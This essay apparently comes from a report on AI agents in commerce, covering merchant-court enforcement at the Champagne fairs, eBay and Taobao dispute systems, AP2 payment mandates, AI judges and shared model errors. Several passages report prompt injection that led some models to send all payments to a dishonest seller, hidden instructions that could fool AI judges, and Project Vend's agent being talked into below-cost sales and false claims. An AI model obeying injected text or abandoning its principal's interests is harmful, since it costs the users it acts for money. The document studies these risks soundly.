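In the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants from Italy, Flanders and France traded at a cycle of fairs in Champagne, east of Paris. Some promised to deliver goods or payment later and could then go home and break the promise. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how a private judge can keep such merchants honest without any power to seize their goods.

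In the model, each merchant meets a new partner in every period and never meets the same one twice. If both are honest, each earns 1. A merchant who cheats an honest partner earns α, which is more than 1, and the victim loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything, which amounts to not trading. Merchants who know nothing about their partners' pasts always cheat. A judge changes this in six steps:

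1. Before trading, each merchant can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment.
2. The two merchants trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim can complain to the judge at a cost of *C*, but only after paying for the inquiry in step 1.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim *J*.
5. The cheat pays the judgment or refuses.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment and reports it to anyone who asks.

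Merchants refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment or who did not consult the judge. Let *f*(*J*) be the full cost to the loser of paying *J*, including whatever is lost in selling assets or sending money a long way. As before, δ is the value today of a dollar next period. The system holds together when

(1 − *Q*)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ max[α − 1, *f*(*C*)].

The left side is the value of all future honest trade, after paying for inquiries. It has to be at least as large as the judgment, or the cheat will refuse to pay and leave the fairs. The judgment has to cost the cheat at least α − 1, the extra profit from cheating. It also has to cover the victim's cost of complaining, or victims won't complain.

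In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, a merchant earns 7 by cheating and 1 by trading honestly. An inquiry costs 1/3, a complaint costs 3, the discount factor δ is 0.9, and half of any payment is lost on the way to the victim. After paying for an inquiry, an honest merchant nets 2/3 a period, and that future income is worth 6. A judgment that costs the loser 6 is just enough to cancel the gain from cheating, and it is the most the loser would pay to keep that income. The victim receives 3, which covers the complaint.

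| Change | What happens |
|---|---|
| The judgment costs the cheat 4 | The cheat still comes out 2 ahead, and the victim would recover only 2, so doesn't complain |
| The judgment costs the cheat 8 | The cheat refuses to pay, because future trade is worth only 6 |
| A complaint costs 4 | The victim would recover only 3, so doesn't complain |
| An inquiry costs two-thirds | Future trade is worth only 3, so the cheat refuses to pay |
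| Merchants trade less often, and δ falls to 0.8 | Future trade is worth about 2.7, so the cheat refuses to pay |
| Merchants can complain without having inquired | They save the fee, and nobody learns of unpaid judgments |

In the original example, the victim spends the entire judgment of 3 on complaining and recovers nothing of what the cheat took. The judgment gives victims just enough reason to report cheats, which protects the next merchant. When the system works, nobody cheats, so its only running cost is the inquiry fee. Real systems cost more because honest people also have disagreements that need settling.

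A judge who keeps the records can abuse them, for example by threatening to record a false judgment unless an honest merchant pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, because the job is valuable and a judge known for extortion could lose it. They did not examine every form of bribery.

Historians dispute whether the fairs worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found that public courts enforced the merchants' contracts. The counts of Champagne appointed wardens who heard complaints at each fair and, by the 1260s, could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. The model explains how a record can give force to a ruling, but the fairs are weak evidence that a record is enough by itself.

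### eBay and PayPal

An online marketplace can enforce rulings more simply, by moving the money or closing the account. eBay had to settle disputes within months of its launch in 1995, and in 2003 it hired Colin Rule to build a system for them. Rule (2017) reports in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* that about 1% of purchases led to a problem, but that this meant more than 60 million disputes a year. The average amount at stake was about $100. A staff of 1,000 mediators would have had about two minutes for each case.

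eBay therefore left most of the work to software. The system first asked the buyer to diagnose the problem, such as an item that never arrived or one that differed from its listing. Sometimes that was enough. A buyer worried about a parcel after four days might learn that delivery from the seller's location normally took seven.

In a real disagreement, the buyer and seller negotiated through eBay's website. Rule found that an angry first message usually led to an angry exchange, so buyers chose their complaint from a form and the software wrote the opening message. Sellers, who already had the money and wanted to avoid bad feedback, could write freely.

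Either side could end the negotiation and ask eBay for a decision. A buyer could do so three business days after contacting the seller, and eBay's staff aimed to answer within 48 hours, according to *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014). eBay and PayPal, which eBay then owned, could refund the buyer. PYMNTS's *A People's Court For Cyber Disputes* reports that 90% of disputes ended without human involvement, which would still leave about 6 million a year for staff.

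At eBay, software alone handled complaints about buyers who won an auction and didn't pay. The buyer had seven days to respond, and the seller could then give the buyer a strike. Too many strikes in a short time led to suspension. A buyer could appeal, but the system secretly granted every first appeal. Since 98% of appeals were first appeals, staff had to read only a few thousand a year. Wrongly forgiving a strike did eBay little harm compared with wrongly suspending a buyer, who might never return.

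Some sellers tried to recover eBay's fee by completing a sale and then falsely reporting that the buyer had cancelled. eBay stopped this by asking the buyer to confirm. Many complaints were about who should pay for returning an item, so eBay made sellers' return terms more detailed and easier to see, and disputes about returns fell by almost 30% within three months.

eBay considered charging users to file a dispute, but few people would pay $30 to argue over $50. It decided instead that keeping customers justified the expense. It also kept cases simple by limiting refunds to the purchase price and original shipping. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's house. The buyer could recover the price of the phone from eBay, but would have to go to court over the house.

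### Juries on Taobao

Some disputes depend on a judgment that software can't make, such as whether a dress matches its photograph. In 2012 Alibaba began letting ordinary Taobao users decide such cases. The buyer and seller first negotiate, and then Taobao's staff try to mediate. If that fails, staff or a jury of users can decide. Sixth Tone reports that Taobao draws juries of 13 at random from 4 million volunteers. It quotes a former employee who said that the difficulty of the cases mattered more than their number.

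Kwan, Yang and Zhang, in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, studied more than 630,000 Taobao disputes that juries decided between June 2016 and February 2018. The median case took 73 minutes, compared with three to four business days when Taobao's staff handled a dispute. Sellers complained that juries favored buyers, who made up 80% of the jurors.

The complaint had some basis. Kwan and colleagues compared the votes of different jurors in the same case and found that jurors who were sellers were about 10% more likely to side with the seller than jurors who were buyers. The bias was larger in close cases and much larger among new jurors, whose gap was as wide as 23 percentage points. For jurors with typical experience, the gap shrank by 95%, to about one point.

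Because the majority decides, many biased votes did not change the result. Kwan and colleagues estimated that bias changed the result in at most 2% of cases, about 12,600 of those they studied. Bigger juries would have helped little, because they would have included more inexperienced jurors. Raising the votes needed to win from seven to 16 would have reduced the number of affected cases by only 4% to 17%, and could have doubled the time to a decision. Sending close cases to experienced jurors and clear ones to beginners would have reduced the number of affected cases by 40% or more.

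The study measures bias between buyers and sellers, not accuracy, because nobody had a separate record of who was right. Its figures don't show mistakes that buyers and sellers both make.

eBay's own experiment with juries, in India from 2008 to 2011, failed partly because too few people served. It chose jurors by invitation, while Taobao let users qualify by passing a test and rewarded them with points, medals and sometimes money, according to Lin (2025), in *Self-Regulatory ODR in China's e-Commerce Market*. Taobao's jurors also had more to do, since they could decide ordinary purchases and sellers' appeals against penalties as well as complaints about reviews.

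Once a Taobao jury decides, Alipay sends the money it holds to the winner. If the seller has already been paid, Taobao can take the refund from a deposit that sellers put up. It can also remove a seller's listings or close the shop. Taobao writes the rules the jury applies. Lin examined 135 rule changes that Taobao published in 2021 after asking users for comments and found that 132 passed after a single round. Taobao did not publish proposals that failed.

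### Who gets to choose the judge

A party that appears in many disputes can learn which arguments work and which judges favor it, while its opponent may have only one case. Rule warned that eBay's sellers had this advantage over buyers. The advantage matters most when the experienced party chooses who decides.

In disputes over internet domain names, complainants, usually trademark owners, could pick which organization heard the case. Rule says they sent their cases to whichever seemed friendliest to complainants. Organizations with more balanced records got little work. American investors and brokerage firms choose arbitrators from random lists, but Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru examined about 9,000 such cases and found that arbitrators who tended to favor the industry were still 40% more likely to be selected than those who favored consumers.

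Competition between courts seems to have worked better in Champagne. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that because merchants could choose among the courts of the counts, the towns and the church, each court had an incentive to judge impartially. One reason may be that a merchant could be the creditor in one dispute and the debtor in the next, whereas trademark owners are almost always the complainants.

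eBay used random-seeming rotation to avoid the problem when car dealers complained of extortion by buyers. Some buyers admitted that a car was as described but threatened to leave bad feedback unless they got something extra. One bad rating could cost a dealer more than $1,000 in lost sales, while the buyer had little to lose. eBay sent these complaints to three outside organizations in turn, so the dealer could not choose among them. It charged dealers $130 a case, which discouraged them from contesting every bad rating.

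AI agents could increase the repeat player's advantage. A company whose agent makes a million purchases would face thousands of disputes and could write its preferred judge into every user's contract, while each user would still face one dispute at a time.

### What a mandate records

When an AI agent makes a purchase, a judge needs to know what the user asked for as well as what the seller promised. A mandate is a signed digital record of what the user authorized the agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) splits it into a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money.

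AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out who signs and checks each document in a purchase. If the user is present, the user sees and signs the final purchase. If the agent is to shop alone, the user signs "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular purchase.

| Document | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout, with the items and price | Seller | Seller, when the agent returns it with the mandate |
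| Open checkout mandate, such as permitted sellers and items | User | Seller |
| Open payment mandate, such as a budget and dates | User | The provider of the payment method, the card network if there is one, and the seller's payment processor |
| Closed checkout mandate | Agent | Seller |
| Closed payment mandate | Agent | The same companies that check the open payment mandate |
| Receipts | Seller and its payment processor | Anyone examining the purchase later |

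The open mandates contain the agent's public key, so a different agent can't use them. Each closed mandate contains a hash of the seller's checkout. If the seller later claims the price was higher, or the user claims the order was for something else, the hash of the checkout they describe won't match the one in the mandate.

AP2 also requires the user to approve the mandates on a "trusted surface", a screen that doesn't rely on an AI language model. Otherwise a confused agent could show the user one thing and get a signature for another. The protocol assumes that the agent might be an attacker, so ordinary software has to do all the checking. A seller may accept a signature traceable to a trusted agent provider instead of to the user's own credential. In that case the evidence of what the user wanted is only as reliable as the provider's claim.

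Each party sees only what it needs. The seller gets the checkout mandate, while the payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. This separation protects the user's bargaining position, because a hotel that knew the guest's budget was 200 might charge 199. But it also leaves the evidence spread across several companies. AP2's designers left it to others to decide how long to keep the records, how to retrieve them and how to use them to settle disputes.

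Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google, and designed it to work with AP2. Verifiable Intent has three layers of signatures. First, the user's bank signs a credential that links the user to a card and lasts about a year, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol. The user then signs the limits on what the agent may do, and the agent signs the purchase. Mastercard published *Verifiable Intent (VI)* as a draft, version 0.1, for others to use and improve.

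In April 2026 Google and Mastercard contributed both designs to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. The alliance's payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, will review and develop them, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*.

A signed limit is hard to apply to a series of purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a user who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. If the agent has already spent $210, a $100 order exceeds the limit, but the shop doesn't know about the earlier orders and the card still works. EMVCo (2026), which manages the technical standards for chip cards, published a draft on September 1 that proposes shared "Intent Services" to track such limits. The draft leaves a common way of identifying agents for possible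 later work.

### The hotel beside the nightclub

Suppose a user tells an AI agent to book "a quiet hotel near the station, under 200". The agent books a room for 190 that is two minutes from the station but next to a nightclub. The user gets no sleep and wants a refund.

The agent has to turn a request such as "a quiet hotel near the station, under 200" into a mandate for the user to sign. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* lists the limits that an AP2 mandate can contain, including permitted sellers and items, a budget, a range of amounts, a range of dates and rules for repeat purchases. "Under 200" fits easily, and "near the station" could become a list of permitted hotels. Nothing on the list fits "quiet", so the agent may use the word when it chooses a hotel but leave it out of the mandate.

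Every check then passes. The record shows that the user approved up to 200, the agent agreed to 190, and the hotel charged 190. A judge who saw only this record would conclude that the agent had followed its instructions. The user might not have noticed that "quiet" was missing from the approval screen.

Developers can add new types of limit to AP2, but each one needs a definition that a program can apply. A "quiet" hotel might be one with no bar within 100 metres open past midnight, or one that past guests gave at least 8 out of 10 for noise. The first definition would exclude a hotel near a late bar even if it had excellent soundproofing, and the second would allow one whose nightclub opened last week. The user would also have to approve a definition before booking, which makes using an agent less convenient.

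Keeping the user's original words would be simpler. The Paypers reports that Chargebacks911, which sells dispute software, advises companies to document an agent's permissions when the user grants them and to log its actions throughout the purchase. In this case, the original request would show that the user asked for quiet, and the log might show that the agent read three reviews complaining about the nightclub.

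Deciding who made the mistake would still require evidence beyond the signed mandate, which would be identical in all three of the following cases. If the hotel advertised quiet rooms, its listing was false and the hotel should pay. If the listing warned guests about the nightclub, the agent made the mistake. If only the reviews mentioned the nightclub, the agent could have found out, and perhaps the hotel should have disclosed it.

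### Five possible judges

A card network's ordinary procedure is the easiest place to complain, but it suits this dispute poorly because it sets the user against the hotel, when the real complaint may be against the company that provided the agent. PayPal says it does not assess an AI agent's intent or behavior, and instead considers questions such as whether the user authorized the payment and whether the seller delivered. The user who got the noisy room would probably lose on those questions.

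An arbitrator could consider what a traveller normally means by "quiet". In *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, Fisher and McCormack (2026) propose extending existing arbitration procedures to disputes between agents. McCormack is president of the American Arbitration Association, and Fisher heads Integra Ledger, a blockchain company, so both could gain from this business. They argue that an agreement is enforceable only if four facts are on record: which human is ultimately responsible, which organization that person represents, what the parties agreed and under which law, and what authority the agent had.

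For the hotel, this would mean recording the full request, the hotel's terms and the governing law at the time of booking. The user's contract with the agent's provider would also have to allow arbitration, because an arbitrator normally has no power over a company that never agreed to arbitration. Cost is another obstacle. If a case cost $130, as it did for eBay's car dealers, a claim for $190 would be worth bringing only if the user had a better than 68% chance of winning. Fisher and McCormack recommend matching the safeguards to the stakes, but their framework is a proposal and does not set a price for small claims.

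AI could make arbitration cheaper. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator, starting with construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft decision before it becomes final. The evidence in a hotel dispute is also mostly documents, but somebody would still have to pay the human reviewer.

Kleros, a service on the Ethereum blockchain, settles disputes with juries of people who have deposited its token. A random draw that favors larger deposits picks the jurors, often three. Jurors who vote with the majority share a fee and take part of the minority's deposits. Kleros rewards jurors for agreeing with each other because the program has no other way to determine who is right. This works best when the obvious answer is also correct. Most jurors would probably agree that a hotel beside a nightclub isn't quiet, but they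 might not agree on whether the hotel or the agent's provider should pay.

A party with enough tokens could also try to pack the jury. If it held 40% of the deposited tokens and everyone else voted honestly, it would have a 35% chance of controlling a jury of three. An appeal to a jury of seven would reduce that to 29%, but the user would have to pay for the appeal.

The cheapest option is an AI model that decides alone, such as the AI evaluators that can release escrow. In 2023 researchers led by Lianmin Zheng asked GPT-4 to choose the better of two chatbot answers. It agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. But AI judges could favor longer answers or change their choice when the researchers reversed the order. Newer models are much stronger, but they can't remove disagreement about what "quiet" means.

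AI models may also reason about law differently from human judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy influenced the judges. A model that decided disputes this way would treat similar cases alike, but it might also hold the user to a signed mandate that left out "quiet".

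Using several AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Three copies of one model may make the same mistakes, so their majority may be right only about 80% of the time. One side could also hide instructions to the judges in the documents it submits, which would fool every copy.

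### When nobody can find the operator

Even a correct ruling does little if the loser can ignore it. A card network or marketplace can take the money from an account it controls. Courts in most countries will enforce an arbitrator's award, but only against a person or company they can identify. Fisher and McCormack point out that an agent's payment method largely determines whether anyone can identify the person or company behind it. A payment company such as Stripe checks who its customers are, while a cryptocurrency wallet may have no name, company or country attached to it.

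If the money is already in escrow, a program can carry out the ruling without having to find the losing party. A Kleros jury's decision can release a deposit this way. But the hotel would have to wait until after the stay for its 190, and the user could recover no more than the deposit.

A public record of unpaid rulings would work like the one the medieval judge kept, but it would fail, as reputation systems do, because new names are cheap. An anonymous operator that can register another agent for a few cents has no reason to pay what the old one owes.

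The remaining option is to hold someone else responsible. In 1242–43, people from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed Italian merchants on their way to Champagne. The count could not arrest the robbers, so he threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the city compensated the victims, as Edwards and Ogilvie recount. A payment network could similarly suspend all the agents a provider had registered until the provider paid an absent operator's debt.

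Suppose a provider earns $2 a month from each of 5,000 agents. A suspension would cost it $10,000 a month, so it would rather pay the hotel guest $190, and it would have reason to check its next customer more carefully. Honest operators would bear some of the cost through higher fees, and might lose their service while the provider disputed the claim. A provider with only a few agents would earn less than the $190 it owed and could close instead of paying, so the network would need a deposit from it in advance.

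## Whether a buyer's own AI agent can do the broker's work

Much of an intermediary's work is reading documents, comparing offers and exchanging messages, which AI agents do quickly and cheaply. A buyer with a good agent might therefore not need a broker, unless the broker contributes something besides this work.

### The case against the middleman

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase proposed that the costs of using markets explain how people organize firms and trade. Shahidi and colleagues list these costs as learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, and argue that AI agents could do all four for almost nothing. LaMontagne, in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, quotes Shahidi as saying that people hire human intermediaries who cost less than doing the work themselves, have expertise they lack, or have done the same kind of deal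 many more times. Shahidi thinks AI agents fill the same role for the same reasons.

The freight broker C.H. Robinson spent about 71% of its gross profit on operating expenses. If the broker on the median load spent the same share, about $117 of its $165 margin went to operating expenses. An AI agent that did all of that work for $5 would save the food company $112 a load.

Cheap AI labor also weakens the argument for shared vetting. Suppose a carrier check costs $60 and twenty shippers each want to use the same carrier once. Separate checks would cost them $1,200. One check by a broker is cheaper if the cost of making sure the broker does it, which Diamond called the delegation cost, is less than $1,140. If an AI agent can do the check for 60 cents, twenty separate checks cost $12, and the broker is cheaper only if the delegation cost is less than $11.40.

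However, brokers can use cheap AI labor too, as C.H. Robinson already does, so the price of hiring a broker should fall along with the cost of doing without one. The internet also largely failed to eliminate price differences, partly because sellers found new ways to make their prices hard to compare. Shahidi and colleagues recall that many economists had expected easier search to eliminate those differences, which is a reason for caution about similar predictions for AI agents.

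Effortless searching can also overload a market with requests. Employers now receive several times as many job applications as before, because AI has made applying easy. If 50 shippers' agents each asked every carrier in the region for a quote, a trucker with one truck would have to answer 50 requests but could accept only one.

### What cheap labor cannot supply

Besides labor, a broker has capital to pay for losses, records of many customers' trades, and power over the other side's money or future business. These don't get cheaper when labor does. The table compares the five trust functions for a buyer's agent working alone.

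| Trust function | What the agent can do | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Read registrations, insurance papers and inspection records, and call the number on file | Private records of how the carrier treated other customers |
| Reputation | Remember its own buyer's trades | Other buyers' trades |
| Escrow | Confirm a deposit and inspect digital work | The seller's trust, since it works for the buyer |
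| Loss absorption | Notice a loss quickly and file a claim | Money |
| Dispute settlement | Collect evidence and argue the case | Authority over the seller |

Vetting is the part of the broker's job that an agent comes closest to being able to do. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that agents could also draw on experience from millions of transactions, which would help with reputation. But some company would have to collect those transactions, correct the record and decide who may see it, so the buyer would be replacing a freight broker with an AI company that does part of the same job.

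Whether a buyer needs someone else's capital to cover losses depends on the buyer's size. Suppose one load in 1,000 ends in the loss of a $50,000 cargo, an average cost of $50 a load. A firm that ships 20 loads a year has a 2% chance of a loss that might ruin it. A firm that ships 20,000 loads can expect about 20 losses a year, or $1 million, and that total will typically vary by around $220,000 from year to year. The large firm can budget for that and let an agent book its trucks, but the small firm still needs a guarantor, however good its agent is.

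A buyer's agent also needs access to the marketplace, which can shut it out even if it is better at shopping than anything the marketplace offers. LaMontagne reports that in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the shopping agent of Perplexity, an AI search company, from using Amazon, after allegations that it had entered the site without permission.

### Finding sellers and choosing among them

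Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft to test the first part of a broker's job, finding sellers and picking one. AI agents for up to 100 imaginary customers dealt with AI agents for up to 300 imaginary businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. A customer's agent searched, sent messages, received proposals and paid with imaginary money. An order counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for. A successful order was worth twice the average price of those items, minus the price paid.

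GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result when the software gave each agent the three best matches. With ordinary text search, the leading commercial models did worse but still beat a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

The agents made worse choices when they got longer lists of results. When the list grew from three businesses to 100, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

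The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received, doing so 60% to 100% of the time depending on the model and the market. They almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10- to 30-fold. Sellers in such a market would gain more from replying quickly than from improving their price or food.

Those models are now old. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 models, including the newer GPT-5.4, on 3,600 choices between hotels. The 179 hotels were real New York properties, but nobody booked a room. Each model saw every choice twice, with the order reversed the second time. Five models, all small, picked the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time. The other 23 responded to what the hotels offered, although some still leaned towards one position.

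This is good evidence that stronger models can compare options they see side by side. It doesn't show whether they still tend to accept the first proposal, because in Magentic Marketplace the proposals arrived one at a time and the agent had to decide whether to wait. Some of the 2025 models that ignored the order of search results still accepted the first offer without waiting for others.

### Trading real goods

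In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment tested how well it could source goods, set prices and deal with customers. The shop lost a small amount of real money, and staff talked the model into selling them items, notably tungsten cubes, well below cost.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5 ran the shop with better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weekly losses became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Humans still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and stepped in when the agent made bad decisions.

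Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested bargaining by AI agents. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent for each employee traded with the others for a week on a budget of $100. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total without human approval, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned. The employees then handed over the goods.

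Anthropic also ran three copies of the market without carrying out the deals. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost a buyer about 12% of the price, close to the 13% that the median freight broker keeps. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

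The participants didn't notice the difference and rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

Project Deal shows that AI agents can negotiate simple trades without help. Anthropic acted as the intermediary, so the project did not test whether agents can trade without one. The company admitted only its own employees, held their budgets and paid them the balance in gift cards afterwards. Sellers also had a reason to deliver that strangers lack, since they would have had to explain any failure to a colleague.

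### Being deceived

Human brokers fall for lies, as they do with fake carriers in freight. In Magentic Marketplace, Bansal and colleagues added false claims to some businesses' descriptions, such as invented awards, made-up reviews and warnings of food poisoning at rival restaurants. They also tried prompt injection, hiding text that looks like an instruction to the AI model. Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these attacks. GPT-4o and two smaller open models were much weaker, and prompt injection often led them to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

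More ordinary sales talk also sways AI agents, although Shahidi and colleagues predicted that capable agents would resist advertising that carries no real information. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) tested this prediction in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed models two matching products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials with seven models, mostly older ones such as GPT-4o, a single sentence could offset a price increase of 1.6% to 21.4%. At the top of that range, a seller of $100 headphones could charge $121 and still win half the sales.

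A model that pays more for a product described as a best-seller might be acting sensibly if the claim is true. But one of the most effective changes added no information. It described one product as kept by nine buyers out of ten and the other as returned by one in ten, which is the same rate. Jev, a newer kind of model that gives the probability of each choice instead of writing text, resisted most of the sentences but not the boldest claims of popularity. No real purchases took place, and the models had no way to check the claims. A broker could have used its own sales records to check whether a product was a best-seller.

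People tried to trick Project Vend's agent. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the shop's new AI chief executive. The agent believed this, confused the name with the job, and announced that a member of staff was now in charge. Freight thieves also rely on people believing unchecked claims when they say they speak for a company. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found ways to get things for free when Anthropic let them try the shop. The shop's agents were Sonnet models from 2025. Newer models are probably harder to fool, but the people trying to fool them also improve.

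### Favoring one side

A human broker may favor whoever pays them or whoever they expect to deal with again, but an AI agent can favor the other side without being paid. Anthropic suspected that Project Vend's agent gave too much away because training it to be helpful had led it to treat customers like friends.

Anthropic added a second AI agent as chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But refunds tripled, store credits doubled, and the chief executive approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. A buyer's agent that was similarly lenient might penalize a carrier too little for a late delivery.

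An agent can also have preferences that its user doesn't share. In *PriceBench*, GPT-5.4 chose rooms costing $247 a night on average, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, chose rooms costing $393 from the same options. Of the 23 models that responded to the options, 11 favored all five big hotel chains over similar independent hotels, and seven still did after Kireyev adjusted for location. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) had also found, in a mock online shop, that different models give the same products very different market shares.

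Users could correct this by stating their preferences, but only if they notice the problem, and in Project Deal they didn't. *The Evolution of Digital Search* (2026) warns that recommendations that look good make people less inclined to explore the alternatives themselves. A broker's customers can at least compare quotes from rival brokers, but someone who uses one agent for everything may never see a second opinion. A language model also can't itself owe the duty of loyalty that the law imposes on human agents.

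### Many buyers with the same weakness

Deception and favoritism are old problems, but it is newer for thousands of buyers to rely on the same decision-maker. If two shippers' agents run on the same model, a lie that fools one will probably fool the other, whereas a lie that fools one human broker may not fool the next, because they have different experience and habits.

Fraud is also easier to develop when many shippers use the same AI model. Suppose a thief writes a message that fools one broker in 100. Sending it to 1,000 brokers produces about ten victims, and each failure risks a report to the police. If 1,000 shippers use the same model, the thief can buy access to it and test hundreds of messages in private, then send only the one that works, which may work on almost all of them. However, the company behind the model can fix the weakness for all its users at once after it finds out.

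Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, simulated a freight market with this kind of uniformity. Fifty AI agents, each acting for a shipper, chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. When the agents ran on GPT models, up to 38 of the 50 picked the same carrier on the first day. Agents running on Claude and Gemini also picked that carrier more often than any other. Even the largest carrier could haul only about four average loads a day, so most of the requests had to go elsewhere.

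The agents may have chosen well, because the favorite carrier in one of the simulated markets combined a low price with high reliability. Its price then rose, which led agents to try cheap carriers with no ratings, so newcomers did get work. Mixing models from different companies had no clear effect on market concentration. Showing each carrier's remaining capacity reduced concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

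The simulation tested only the choice of carrier, with imaginary money and no theft. Its carriers were honest, so the agents did little lasting harm by choosing the same one. A thief who bought an established carrier with a clean record and quoted a low price would look just like the agents' favorite, and most agents might choose the thief on the same morning.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured shared mistakes directly. They gave copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, the same questions and recorded which ones each copy got wrong. The correlation between two copies' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If *n* forecasters have errors with correlation ρ, they are worth only

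*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. Ten copies were worth about 1.4, and the researchers found no benefit from going up to 40, because the formula can never exceed 1/ρ. Models from different developers had a correlation of about 0.40, so ten of them were worth about 2.2. The questions were about popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike, and the models were far weaker than today's best. But Begin and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 350 models in which shared errors increased with capability.

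Copies of one model are poor checks on each other, as with panels of AI judges. In Project Vend, the AI chief executive had many of the same blind spots as the AI shopkeeper. Anthropic attributed this to both using the same model.

### Why insurers should worry

A guarantor can predict its total losses only if the individual losses are mostly unrelated, so shared errors make a guarantee more expensive even if the number of errors doesn't rise.

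Suppose AI agents arrange 10,000 loads a year, each worth $50,000, and hand one in 1,000 to a thief. The average loss is $50 a load. If the thefts are unrelated, the total loss varies from year to year with a standard deviation of about $158,000. An insurer that keeps three times that amount in reserve, at a cost of 10% a year, has to add about $5 a load, which brings the premium to about $55.

By the same formula, a correlation of just 0.01 between the errors would make the 10,000 loads spread risk only as well as 99 unrelated ones. Begin and colleagues measured a much higher correlation, 0.70, but their copies answered identical questions, while these agents book different loads. The standard deviation would rise tenfold, to about $1.6 million. The reserve would cost $48 a load instead of $5, raising the premium to $98 even though the average loss hasn't changed. Signing up more customers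 would barely help. With a million loads, the reserve would cost less than 50 cents a load if the thefts were unrelated, but still about $47 with this correlation.

Automated systems have failed together before. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to one another are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. Gary Gensler, as chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warned that AI could encourage herding because firms would be "getting the same signal from a base model" (quoted in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2026).

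Brokers and card issuers that promise to cover agents' mistakes take on the same risk, and so does a broker that uses one AI model to vet every carrier. An insurer could limit how much it covers for agents that use any one model, as property insurers limit how many houses they cover on one stretch of coast. But it would have to know which model each agent uses, and owners can switch models at any time.

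## What duties the companies behind AI agents accept

An AI agent that does a broker's work doesn't have a broker's legal duties. The companies that provide AI agents decide in their terms how much responsibility to accept, and lawmakers have only begun to set a minimum.

### What a human agent owes

Suppose the Ohio food company asks a freelance buyer to book a truck to Texas for no more than $1,300. In American law the buyer is an agent, meaning someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists the duties the buyer owes the company. The buyer must be loyal, and so can't take money from a carrier for steering the load its way unless the company knows and consents. The buyer must also use the care and skill normal in the trade, follow instructions, pass on facts the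 company would want to know, and keep records of the money handled for the company.

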